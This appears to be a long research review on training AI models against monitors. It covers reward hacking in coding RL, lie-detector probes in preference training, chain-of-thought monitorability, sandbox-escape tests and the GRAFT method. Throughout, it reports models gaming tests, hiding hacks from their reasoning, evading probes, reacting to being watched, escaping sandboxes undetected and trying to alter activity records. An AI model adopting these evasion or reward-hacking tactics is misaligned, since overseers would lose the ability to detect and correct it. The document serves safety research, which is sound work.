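The penalty compares rollouts only within their group, so it has no target level. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem pass the visible test, seven with a ψ of 1 and one late rollout with a ψ of 0. Each of the seven has a z of 0.38 and loses that much reward, while the late rollout loses none. After GRPO normalizes the rewards, the late rollout has an advantage of about 2.65, and the other seven each have −0.38. These figures are the same whether the late rollout is honest or a hack.

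The pressure does not ease as scores fall. If seven rollouts score 0 and one scores 0.4, that one has a z-score of 2.65, and it would have the same z-score if it scored only 0.04. The penalty disappears once every rollout in the group scores zero, and the policy can reach that point by delaying its answer without giving up the hack. The format rules make this easy because they require at least 200 characters and 40 words of reasoning, and generic text counts toward both minimums.

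Once delayed hacks and honest solutions both incur zero penalty, they differ only in task reward, which is higher for the hacks. The policy passed the visible test in 91–95% of rollouts in the runs dominated by hacks, compared with 44–58% in the others. As in the earlier coding example with undetectable hacks, a stronger penalty would not change this difference in reward.

A penalty on ψ itself would at least shrink as scores fell, but it would still reward delay because it would treat a late hack the same as a late honest answer.

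The size of the penalty is also uninformative during training. Because each group's scores are standardized, the average penalty stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs. The training logs included this average but not the raw scores, so Zhou and Tao could describe the raw scores only at the end of training.

### Telling the runs apart

A developer with only the visible test and the monitor might choose the wrong run. The full-curve run with seed 1 had a median score of zero and passed the visible test in 94.5% of rollouts, the best combination of the six, but it also had the most hacks.

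Other measurements did not settle the question. Zhou and Tao cut the reasoning at 30%, a point that neither monitor had used, and forced the model to answer there. These answers rarely matched the final code in any of the six runs. They also applied the frozen probe to the final rollouts. Its average score was 0.54 in the full-curve run with 15.6% hacks and 0.25 in the full-curve run with 88.3% hacks, whereas a working probe would score higher in the run with more hacks.

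Among rollouts that passed the visible test, 70–79% also passed the held-out tests in the three better runs, compared with at most 3.4% in the three worse ones. This comparison leaves out rollouts that failed the visible test, so a policy that had only become worse at coding would not produce this gap. The researchers also read 90 rollouts from the better runs that had failed the visible test, and judged that 88 were real attempts with mistakes.

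The labels are imperfect because each problem has only two held-out tests. A more thorough hack could pass all three tests and be labeled honest, and honest code with an ordinary bug could be labeled a hack. The second error matters most in the better runs, where it could account for some of the 9–16% of rollouts labeled as hacks. Neither error is likely to explain a difference as large as 9% versus 94%.

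### A probe read in the wrong place

The runs with the probe failed for an unrelated reason. Zhou and Tao measured the probe's AUROC of 0.775 by reading it at the end of the policy's code. During training, however, the program first added a fixed question and answer about whether the response was truthful, and read the probe at the end of that exchange. There, the probe's score stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded step to the last.

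The probe's score was always close to zero, so it subtracted almost nothing from any reward, and these policies trained almost as if they had no monitor. Hacks made up 95–97% of rollouts in all three runs. The probe carried no information at the position where the program read it, so these policies did not have to learn to evade it, unlike those in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. Like the misread judge answers, this failure is one reason a check may flag little.

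Reading a probe at this position can work if developers also fit it there. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a probe fitted and read after the same kind of question. The share of hacks among passing solutions fell from 82–85% to about 4% with a strong penalty, but only to 53% with a penalty one-twentieth as large.

The same study also shows how evasion differs from a misread probe. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word frequencies to penalize the policy, the detector's AUROC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 over 240 steps as the policy changed. Zhou and Tao's probe, by contrast, never worked during training. Running the complete training program on a few known hacks before the first step would have exposed the probe's fault.

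### What three seeds can show

Zhou and Tao's main result is that a zero score can occur with either few hacks or many. Three runs per monitor are enough to show this, because it takes only one run of each kind, and both monitors produced both kinds. The penalty also almost certainly lowers the score, since the median was zero in all six penalized runs and 1 in the unmonitored run and the three probe runs.

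There are too few runs to show how often a penalized policy ends up full of hacks. The full-curve monitor avoided this in one run of three, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. There are also too few to rank the two monitors. Zhou and Tao note that even three successes for one and none for the other would give a p-value of 0.1.

The penalty also may not have reduced hacking at all. Hacks came to dominate all three probe runs and three of the six penalized runs. If the penalty made no difference, a split that favorable to it would still occur about 24% of the time. This calculation excludes the unmonitored run because that run had to have a high hacking share to be used as the baseline.

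More precise comparisons would take many more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it takes 16 seeds per method to establish a 5-point gain and about 99 to establish a 2-point gain. The hacking shares in the three full-curve runs have a standard deviation of about 44 points, so by the same calculation, detecting even a 20-point difference between two monitors would take roughly 75 runs of each. The formula is only a rough guide when results cluster at two extremes. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were also too few to rank the methods.

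One of the six penalized runs is a replacement. The first run with the single-cut monitor and seed 0 ended up producing useless code that met the format rules but never passed the visible test, so Zhou and Tao discarded it and ran that seed again.

The three better runs may also have ended too soon, at step 120, to reach the hacking phase. Zhou and Tao dated the start of this phase to the first of five consecutive steps in which fewer than 10% of rollouts passed the held-out tests. The penalized runs that reached it did so at steps 40, 54 and 96.

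## Lie detectors in preference training

The monitors in the coding and early-commitment experiments scored the policy's own rollouts. A detector can also be used earlier, while labelers compare pairs of responses to produce the policy's training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a lie-detecting probe. Some of the resulting policies were mostly honest, but others lied in about nine of ten responses, and the probe missed nearly all of those lies.

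### From flags to preferences

The setup assumes two kinds of labeler. Low-cost labelers cannot recognize a lie and tend to prefer it to the truth. High-cost labelers know the facts and prefer the truth. The procedure has four steps:

1. High-cost labelers mark a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive, and a probe learns to tell the two apart.
2. The probe reads every response in the remaining data. Flagged responses go to high-cost labelers, and low-cost labelers handle the rest.
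3. The labelers' judgments determine which response in each pair is preferred and which is rejected.
4. A training algorithm fits the policy to these preferences.

The procedure saves labels when lies are rare. If 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, finding 300 lies to train the probe takes about 3,000 high-cost labels. A probe with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate then flags another 15,000 responses for review. The same 18,000 labels, assigned at random, would cover only about 15% of the lies.

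Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by frontier language models. Each example gives an assistant background facts and a user's question, followed by one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. Their probe was a logistic regression on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the answer's last token. They trained it on 5% of the data, and it had an AUROC of 0.993.

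A formula stood in for the labelers. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. The probability that the label favors the lie is

exp(value of lie) / (exp(value of lie) + exp(value of truth))

A missed lie therefore wins 73% of comparisons. For a caught lie, the formula gives 12%, although the paper states 5%.

### Two ways to learn from the same labels

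Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these labels with two algorithms. For GRPO, a reward model learns to predict the preferences. The policy then writes eight answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses no reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training. It learns from the fixed pairs by minimizing

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

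Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In both methods, the reference model was a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

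GPT-4o then judged the trained policies' answers to held-out questions. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of these policies, each tested on 100 questions, and the original model.

| Model | Recall of the probe used for labeling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | none used | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

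With a KL coefficient of 0.1, GRPO policies went from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as the detector's recall fell through a narrow range. The paper gives the threshold as about 60%, 70% and 75% in different places, and below it the policies lied in more than 85% of answers. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at realistic recall. The original model's deception rate of 22% is surprisingly high, partly because some prompts state that outsiders have compromised the assistant and are forcing it to lie.

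### Why exploration helps a policy evade the probe

At a recall of 57%, lies win about 38% of comparisons (0.57 × 12% + 0.43 × 73%). A policy that couldn't tell which lies the probe misses would therefore do better by telling the truth. The GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers, so it must have found lies that the probe misses far more often than those in the dataset.

GRPO makes this search easy. Suppose a policy lies in all eight answers to a question, and the probe has a 20% chance of missing each lie. At least one lie goes undetected in 83% of groups. If exactly one does and the reward model scores it correctly, it gets a large advantage over the other seven. The update makes that kind of lie more common, so the next batch contains more variations of it.

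Each DPO pair contains one lie and one truthful answer, so training never compares a lie the detector caught with one it missed. DPO also doesn't score any new wording the policy might produce. The policy can still learn how often the labels favor lies overall, and its deception rate stayed close to that frequency.

Exploration could plausibly explain the gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. GRPO also optimizes against a learned reward model, and the DPO runs included an extra term that directly rewards imitating the preferred answers. A cleaner test would vary how much the policy explores within a single algorithm.

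The probe always read the answers through the original model, so changes in the policy's own activations could not affect a label. The policies evaded the probe through wording alone, often with evasive answers or partial truths. In Wong and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the penalty came from a probe on the policy's own activations, and those activations shifted as a result.

The probe's scores still partly separated the deceptive GRPO policy's lies from truthful answers. Almost all of the policy's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. A lower threshold could have caught those lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

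### How much recall is enough

High recall makes lying less rewarding and leaves the reward model with fewer missed lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested a second type of reward model and found that it recognized about 55% of the lies the probe missed when the probe's recall was 70%, but only about 35% when recall was 88%.

This second reward model learned directly from the values assigned to each answer, while the standard one had only noisy preferences. Policies trained with it became honest only above about 75% recall, compared with about 60% for the standard one. The recall a developer needs therefore depends on how well the rest of the training system can learn the probe's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn these mistakes from fewer examples, although larger models also gave more accurate probes. Deception rates showed no clear trend across policies with one,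 three and eight billion parameters, but all were low when recall was above 90%.

Higher recall also requires more labels. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increased recall from about 68% to 91%. On the 58,500 pairs used for preference training, this adds only about 530 false alarms but sends roughly 13,500 more lies to high-cost labelers.

To avoid that expense, Cundy and Gleave tried rejecting flagged answers automatically. The results were similar at recalls between 50% and 90%, but deception rose again when recall exceeded 90%. They suggest that frequent false alarms give the reward model extra information about what the probe flags.

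The probe's design also matters. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that once responses grew longer, policies easily evaded probes that read only the last token. They switched to a design that searches the whole response for suspicious passages. Cundy and Gleave used a last-token probe and limited answers to 103 tokens, so their recall thresholds may be too optimistic for tasks with long answers.

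### When the KL penalty keeps a policy honest

The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when recall was moderate. At a recall of about 68%, GRPO policies trained with a coefficient below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and deception fell toward zero as the coefficient increased. At a recall of about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. DPO policies trained at about 90% recall lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every coefficient tested.

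A strong KL penalty helped because the reference model rarely lied. As the theory predicts, the penalty limits how much optimization can amplify rare behavior, but it would also preserve lying if the reference model lied often. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy wrote nearly every answer in the same hedged template, which a developer could notice without a lie detector.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for frontier models. Guo and colleagues used the same KL coefficient, 0.001, for DeepSeek-R1, but the coefficients are not directly comparable because the rewards had different scales.

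### Newer tests with fixed and updated detectors

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also trained a policy with DPO on labels from a probe. Before training, Gemma-3-1B generated five responses to each prompt, and the responses the probe scored as least and most toxic formed a pair. Training reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards. Training on labels from a text classifier instead reduced them further, to 11%, but a new probe trained afterwards reached an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training on probe labels. These results fit the idea that fixed pairs limit evasion, but they come from one noisy run per method and include no comparison with GRPO.

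Updating the detector can make training safer even when the policy explores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reduced harmful answers by refitting probes during training. It applied the same method to honesty in Qwen3-14B, with the model generating new answers at each step. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

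Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because the experimenters chose the checkpoint with the best MASK score on the same 100 prompts. The refitting reused the original labeled examples, so it can correct for changes in how the model represents them, but it adds no examples of new kinds of lies.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports a similar benefit from updating the monitors of agents that search for information or shop online. With a fixed monitor, deception declined, then rose sharply. A strict fixed monitor also stopped agents from learning their tasks, while a lenient one missed the deception. Weaker monitors generally needed more updates to expose deception.

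### The dispute over training on detectors

Even when training succeeds, it can make a detector less useful for later audits. The lies that GRPO policies still told almost always passed the probe used to train them, so the same probe would be a poor tool for finding those lies. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because if they train on a tool that reveals how the model reached that output, the model learns to defeat the tool and they can no longer see misbehavior.

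*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from Cundy and Gleave's institute, FAR.AI, describes what developers could lose if lie detectors stop working. A deceptive model might lie to pass its safety evaluations and then cause harm after release, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. A working lie detector could expose it during the evaluations.

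Nanda responds that all training toward good behavior optimizes an imperfect proxy, and sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. Nanda also questions how much developers would lose, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy. One commenter replies that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and the internals, but one who trains on the internals has nothing deeper to check. The commenter also worries that companies will assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise.

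The objection is hard to limit to model internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) says the researcher John Wentworth also applies it to human ratings of outputs, because they too reward bad behavior that looks good. The post itself favors training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward uses in language models. Byrnes defends research on a different design, in which rewards change what a system wants but not the beliefs that the detector reads. Training would then have no direct way to hide those beliefs. In a later footnote, Byrnes concedes that if the system happened on a deceptive plan that the detector missed, rewards would still reinforce it. Cundy and Gleave's results show that this gap can be serious, since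 their policies evaded a probe even though its underlying model never changed.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, is more optimistic about using a frozen model. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath, describes training a policy to avoid false statements, using rewards from a probe on a frozen copy. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained policy. The essay gives no detection rates, so its probe cannot be compared directly with Cundy and Gleave's.

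Nanda worries more about developers repeatedly retraining a probe than about their using a frozen one, because retraining could teach a model to represent lies in ways that no probe can read. The honesty experiment with Qwen3-14B offers some evidence against this. After training, new linear probes separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as before. The experimenters leave open whether this would hold under stronger optimization.

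Another proposal is to train with some tools and audit with others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method until none is left. McGrath suggests using fast tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for a final audit, but acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. Wong and colleagues saw this happen when policies trained against one LLM judge also misled three others. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a monitor that plays no part in labeling. They also recommend recall above 90%, training on fixed pairs and a strong KL penalty toward an honest model.

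## Written reasoning as a check at frontier laboratories

A monitor can read the text in which a model reasons before it acts, whereas a lie-detecting probe has to infer what the model represents from its activations. OpenAI uses such monitors to detect reward hacking in its frontier models and in the agents it runs internally, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

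Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from such evidence.

### Why reasoning can reveal a hack

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word, so on hard tasks it stores intermediate steps in its written reasoning. A plan to exploit a test may therefore appear there before the model carries it out. An earlier paper from the same OpenAI team, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

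Written reasoning doesn't have to be complete for monitoring to work. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication never writes that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the calculation. Monitoring fails if the text leaves out something the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

An ordinary task reward doesn't prevent either failure. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out that training shapes the reasoning to help produce high-reward outputs, while a monitor uses it for a different purpose. A policy that can hack equally well without mentioning the hack loses no reward by leaving it out. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations therefore warned in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), that the opportunity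 to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

### Google's accidental penalty

In a small run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, which damaged this signal. Google published measurements from the run in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

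A penalty on reasoning that mentions a hack works like the probe penalties in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. When two rollouts contain the same hack, the one that doesn't mention it in its reasoning gets a higher reward, so training favors reasoning that leaves the hack out.

During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.

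The first figure measures a 61% fall in words, not in the number of hacks that the model admitted to. This difference matters when estimating the total number of hacks, which none of the three figures measures directly. The table starts from 100 hacks and shows what the two silent shares imply under different assumptions.

| Assumption | All hacks at the end | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
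| Hacks rose by 26%, like the solution features | 126 | 80 | 46 |
| The number of hacks stayed the same | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Mentioned hacks fell by 61%, like the words | 54 | 35 | 20 |
| Start of training, for comparison | 100 | 89 | 11 |

If admitted hacks had fallen as much as the words did, total hacking would have dropped by almost half. The solution features suggest otherwise, and they are better evidence because they come from what the model did rather than what it wrote about it. They are still an indirect measure, since honest solutions can share some of them.

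The number of silent hacks rose in every row. It would have fallen only if total hacking had dropped by more than 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in suspicious features.

If hacks did rise by 26%, a monitor that flagged every admitted hack and nothing else would have raised about 10% fewer flags, and its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a much larger apparent improvement. The check still partly worked, because the model still mentioned most of its hacks.

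Google also examined a comparable run after removing this pressure on the reasoning, and hack-related statements stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks, although it comes from only two runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty also increased hacking, which often rises during training anyway.

### What the laboratories promise

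Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's commitment is worded a little more loosely. According to Guan and colleagues, the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to the reasoning, and to keep testing how monitorable its models are. Both positions allow a monitor to read the reasoning but restrict its use in training, much as some researchers in the dispute over lie detectors would restrict training on probes.

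A policy of this kind works only if the training code implements it correctly. Google's run shows that a developer can break the rule by accident, and anyone who didn't know about the mistake would see a falling count of suspicious words as success.

Exempting the reasoning from the penalty may not be enough either. The same network produces both the reasoning and the output, so training that discourages certain outputs can also change the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which models trained only on their outputs learned to obscure their reasoning, including on tasks they had not seen in training.

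A KL penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. Honest-sounding reasoning stays close to what the reference model would write, so the model only has to depart from it briefly at the end to hack. A strong KL penalty kept policies honest in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, but those policies could change only their answers.

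### Whether the signal weakens by itself

Written reasoning can also become less informative when nobody trains against it. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that does this well has less need to write its plans down. The second is *controllability*, how well a model can change what its reasoning contains when told to, because a more controllable model is better able to leave its plans out.

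Different stages of development affected the two abilities:

| Stage | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve it |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so this loss of monitorability comes with ordinary progress, and no rule about rewards would prevent it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), forum user draganover compiles further evidence for the link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures.

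The finding on reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that this ability fell quickly with more post-training. The November result is only that reinforcement learning *can* increase it, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Poor control isn't universal, either. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, which nobody knew when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

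Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* confirms earlier reports that monitorability can rise in the early stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect depended strongly on the data, and diverse problems and instruction-following data were especially important.

Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently won't necessarily do so when it is free to write. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

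### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of the results is that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard math problems without written working. 凤凰网科技 describes several others in detail.

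In a test of controllability, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit content, the test does not measure how often a model would do so without being told to.

In another experiment, models were told to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, did so in 32%.

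These percentages exclude episodes in which the model refused the task. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The researchers also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% therefore measures what the model can do when it tries, not how it behaves in use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

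The monitor in the sandbox test could not read the models' written reasoning, so the test shows how monitoring might perform if that reasoning stopped being informative. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning as a check.

Models also react to being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was present. A monitor's recall in an obvious test may therefore not apply to ordinary use, even if the policy's weights are the same.

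The developers report the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had sometimes tried to alter their own activity records or weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

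This decline should matter first for simple hacks. Special-casing a visible test takes far less reasoning than a long attack on a computer system, so a capable model can do it with little written planning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If monitorability declines by default, leaving the reasoning alone will not preserve it. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that makes the reasoning more informative about the output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behavior, so the policy has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

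Their objective is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the amount that the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of rollouts. The program then calculates how probable each output would be after its own reasoning and after the reasoning of every rollout in the group:

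reward = [log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability over all the reasoning in the group)] / length of the output

If a one-token output in a group of four has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

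To make the method more cautious, the program caps the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so the policy gains nothing by improving reasoning that is already among the most informative. It also limits how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can move from those of the starting policy, measured by chi-squared divergence. Without this limit, the policy could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. Giving a phrase a new meaning would change the outputs that follow it, and that change would count against the limit.

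### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had already been trained to reason more briefly. An LLM judge rated how completely and clearly its reasoning explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after the model learned to reason briefly. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. It also recovered 42% of the loss on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition math, though it included neither kind of question.

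The second model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent and denied product defects. It obscured its reasoning, which it had learned to do from documents describing a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, without any reward for evasion.

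The table shows how often these two models misbehaved and how often a monitor caught them. The last column is the misbehavior rate multiplied by the share of cases the monitor missed, so it is approximate where those figures are averages over several runs.

| Model | Misbehavior | Recall | Undetected misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
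| Coding, no limit on divergence | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, full method | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |
| Customer support, no limit on divergence | 0% | none to catch | 0% |

Despite looking better, the version without the limit had a false positive rate of 20% in the coding task, compared with 4% for the full method. It also solved only 21% of the problems correctly, compared with 49%. Failed attempts had replaced much of the hacking: 11% of its rollouts were hacks, and nearly 70% were neither hacks nor correct solutions.

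Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways the method can work. A policy may keep misbehaving and reveal it, or it may switch to different reasoning that leads to different behavior. The coding policy mostly switched. When the researchers swapped the reasoning of the old and new policies, they found that the new reasoning would have led the old policy to write correct code too. The monitor also still missed most of the remaining hacks, with a recall of 37%.

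The method also helped undamaged models. After a DeepSeek model was trained on three sets of harmful requests, the stronger of two monitors predicted unsafe answers from the model's reasoning more accurately, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Probes also improved, by 3 to 9 points.

### Informative without being faithful

A policy can satisfy this objective without faithful reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), shows that monitoring requires some mutual information between reasoning and output, but that this is not sufficient because a monitor may be unable to extract the information in the text.

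Suppose two rollouts in a group of four contain the same one-token hack, and the other two contain the same one-token honest answer. One neutral opening phrase always precedes the hack, and a different one always precedes the honest answer. Each output then has a probability of 1 after its own opening and 0 after the other, so every rollout scores log 2, or 0.69. The scores would be the same if the reasoning openly described the hack.

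The limit on divergence makes it harder for the policy to develop such a code during this training, but it would help preserve a code that the starting policy already has. The rise in recall shows that the two damaged models became easier for an ordinary monitor to read, but a policy trained for longer against a stronger monitor might start with a better-established code.

Reasoning can also predict an output without having produced it. A policy would score well if it settled on an answer and then wrote a justification ending in that answer, or if it drafted its hack in full and called the draft a solution. A monitor might recognize the hack from the draft, but the draft would not show why the model chose it.

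Anwar and colleagues tested whether the reasoning influenced the answer. They sampled new endings from successive points in the reasoning and counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. The share of responses with at least one such passage rose from 37% to 41–42% in the shortened GPT-OSS model and from 42% to 43–46% in the undamaged version. These increases are weak evidence, because the 95% intervals overlap widely and longer reasoning has more chances to contain such a passage. In the shortened model, these passages also became more common relative to the length of the reasoning, which is somewhat better evidence.

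The objective has a further gap when every rollout for a prompt contains an identical hack, because the reasoning then has no differences in output to predict. The reward is zero whether the reasoning reveals the hack or conceals it, so the objective does not train the policy to be more open.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries more direct methods, including one that bases rewards on a monitor's judgments. Measured monitorability generally improved, including with other monitors, but the paper's two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. Basing rewards on a monitor's judgments also makes training depend on a monitor again, which the mutual information objective avoids. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether their own gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

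## Using a monitor's verdict without rewarding it

A developer whose monitor catches only some hacks can keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward and use it to choose which parts of the model to update on each rollout. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, GRAFT. The policy may hack during training, but the updates from flagged hacks go into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end.

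Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a monitor's flags lower the reward, more training can make a policy better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem. With a safe method, Baum argues, more training should produce more safety.

### Two removable sets of parameters

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small networks, or *adapters*, to every layer. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the adapters together make up about 0.7% of the parameters. The *retain adapter* is meant to learn the task, and the *forget adapter* is meant to learn the hacking. The table shows which rollouts update each adapter.

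| Rollout | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged | Both | None | Doubled |
| From the anchor environment | Retain only | Normal | None |

A flagged rollout changes only half of the new parameters. Without the doubling, its behavior would spread more slowly than unflagged behavior that earned the same reward, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

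The *anchor environment* is a separate task, ideally one that allows no hacks. Developers train the model on it with only the retain adapter switched on, which is how the model will run after they delete the forget adapter. Without this step, training would never directly optimize the final model's outputs.

GRAFT changes the incentives without changing the rewards. In the earlier group of 16 coding rollouts, which had one flagged hack, one unflagged hack, four honest successes and ten failures, it subtracts the mean reward of the 15 unflagged rollouts (0.33) and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group (0.48).

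| Method | Flagged hack | Unflagged hack | Honest success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | −0.67 | 1.48 | 1.48 | −0.67 |
| GRAFT | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 | −0.69 |

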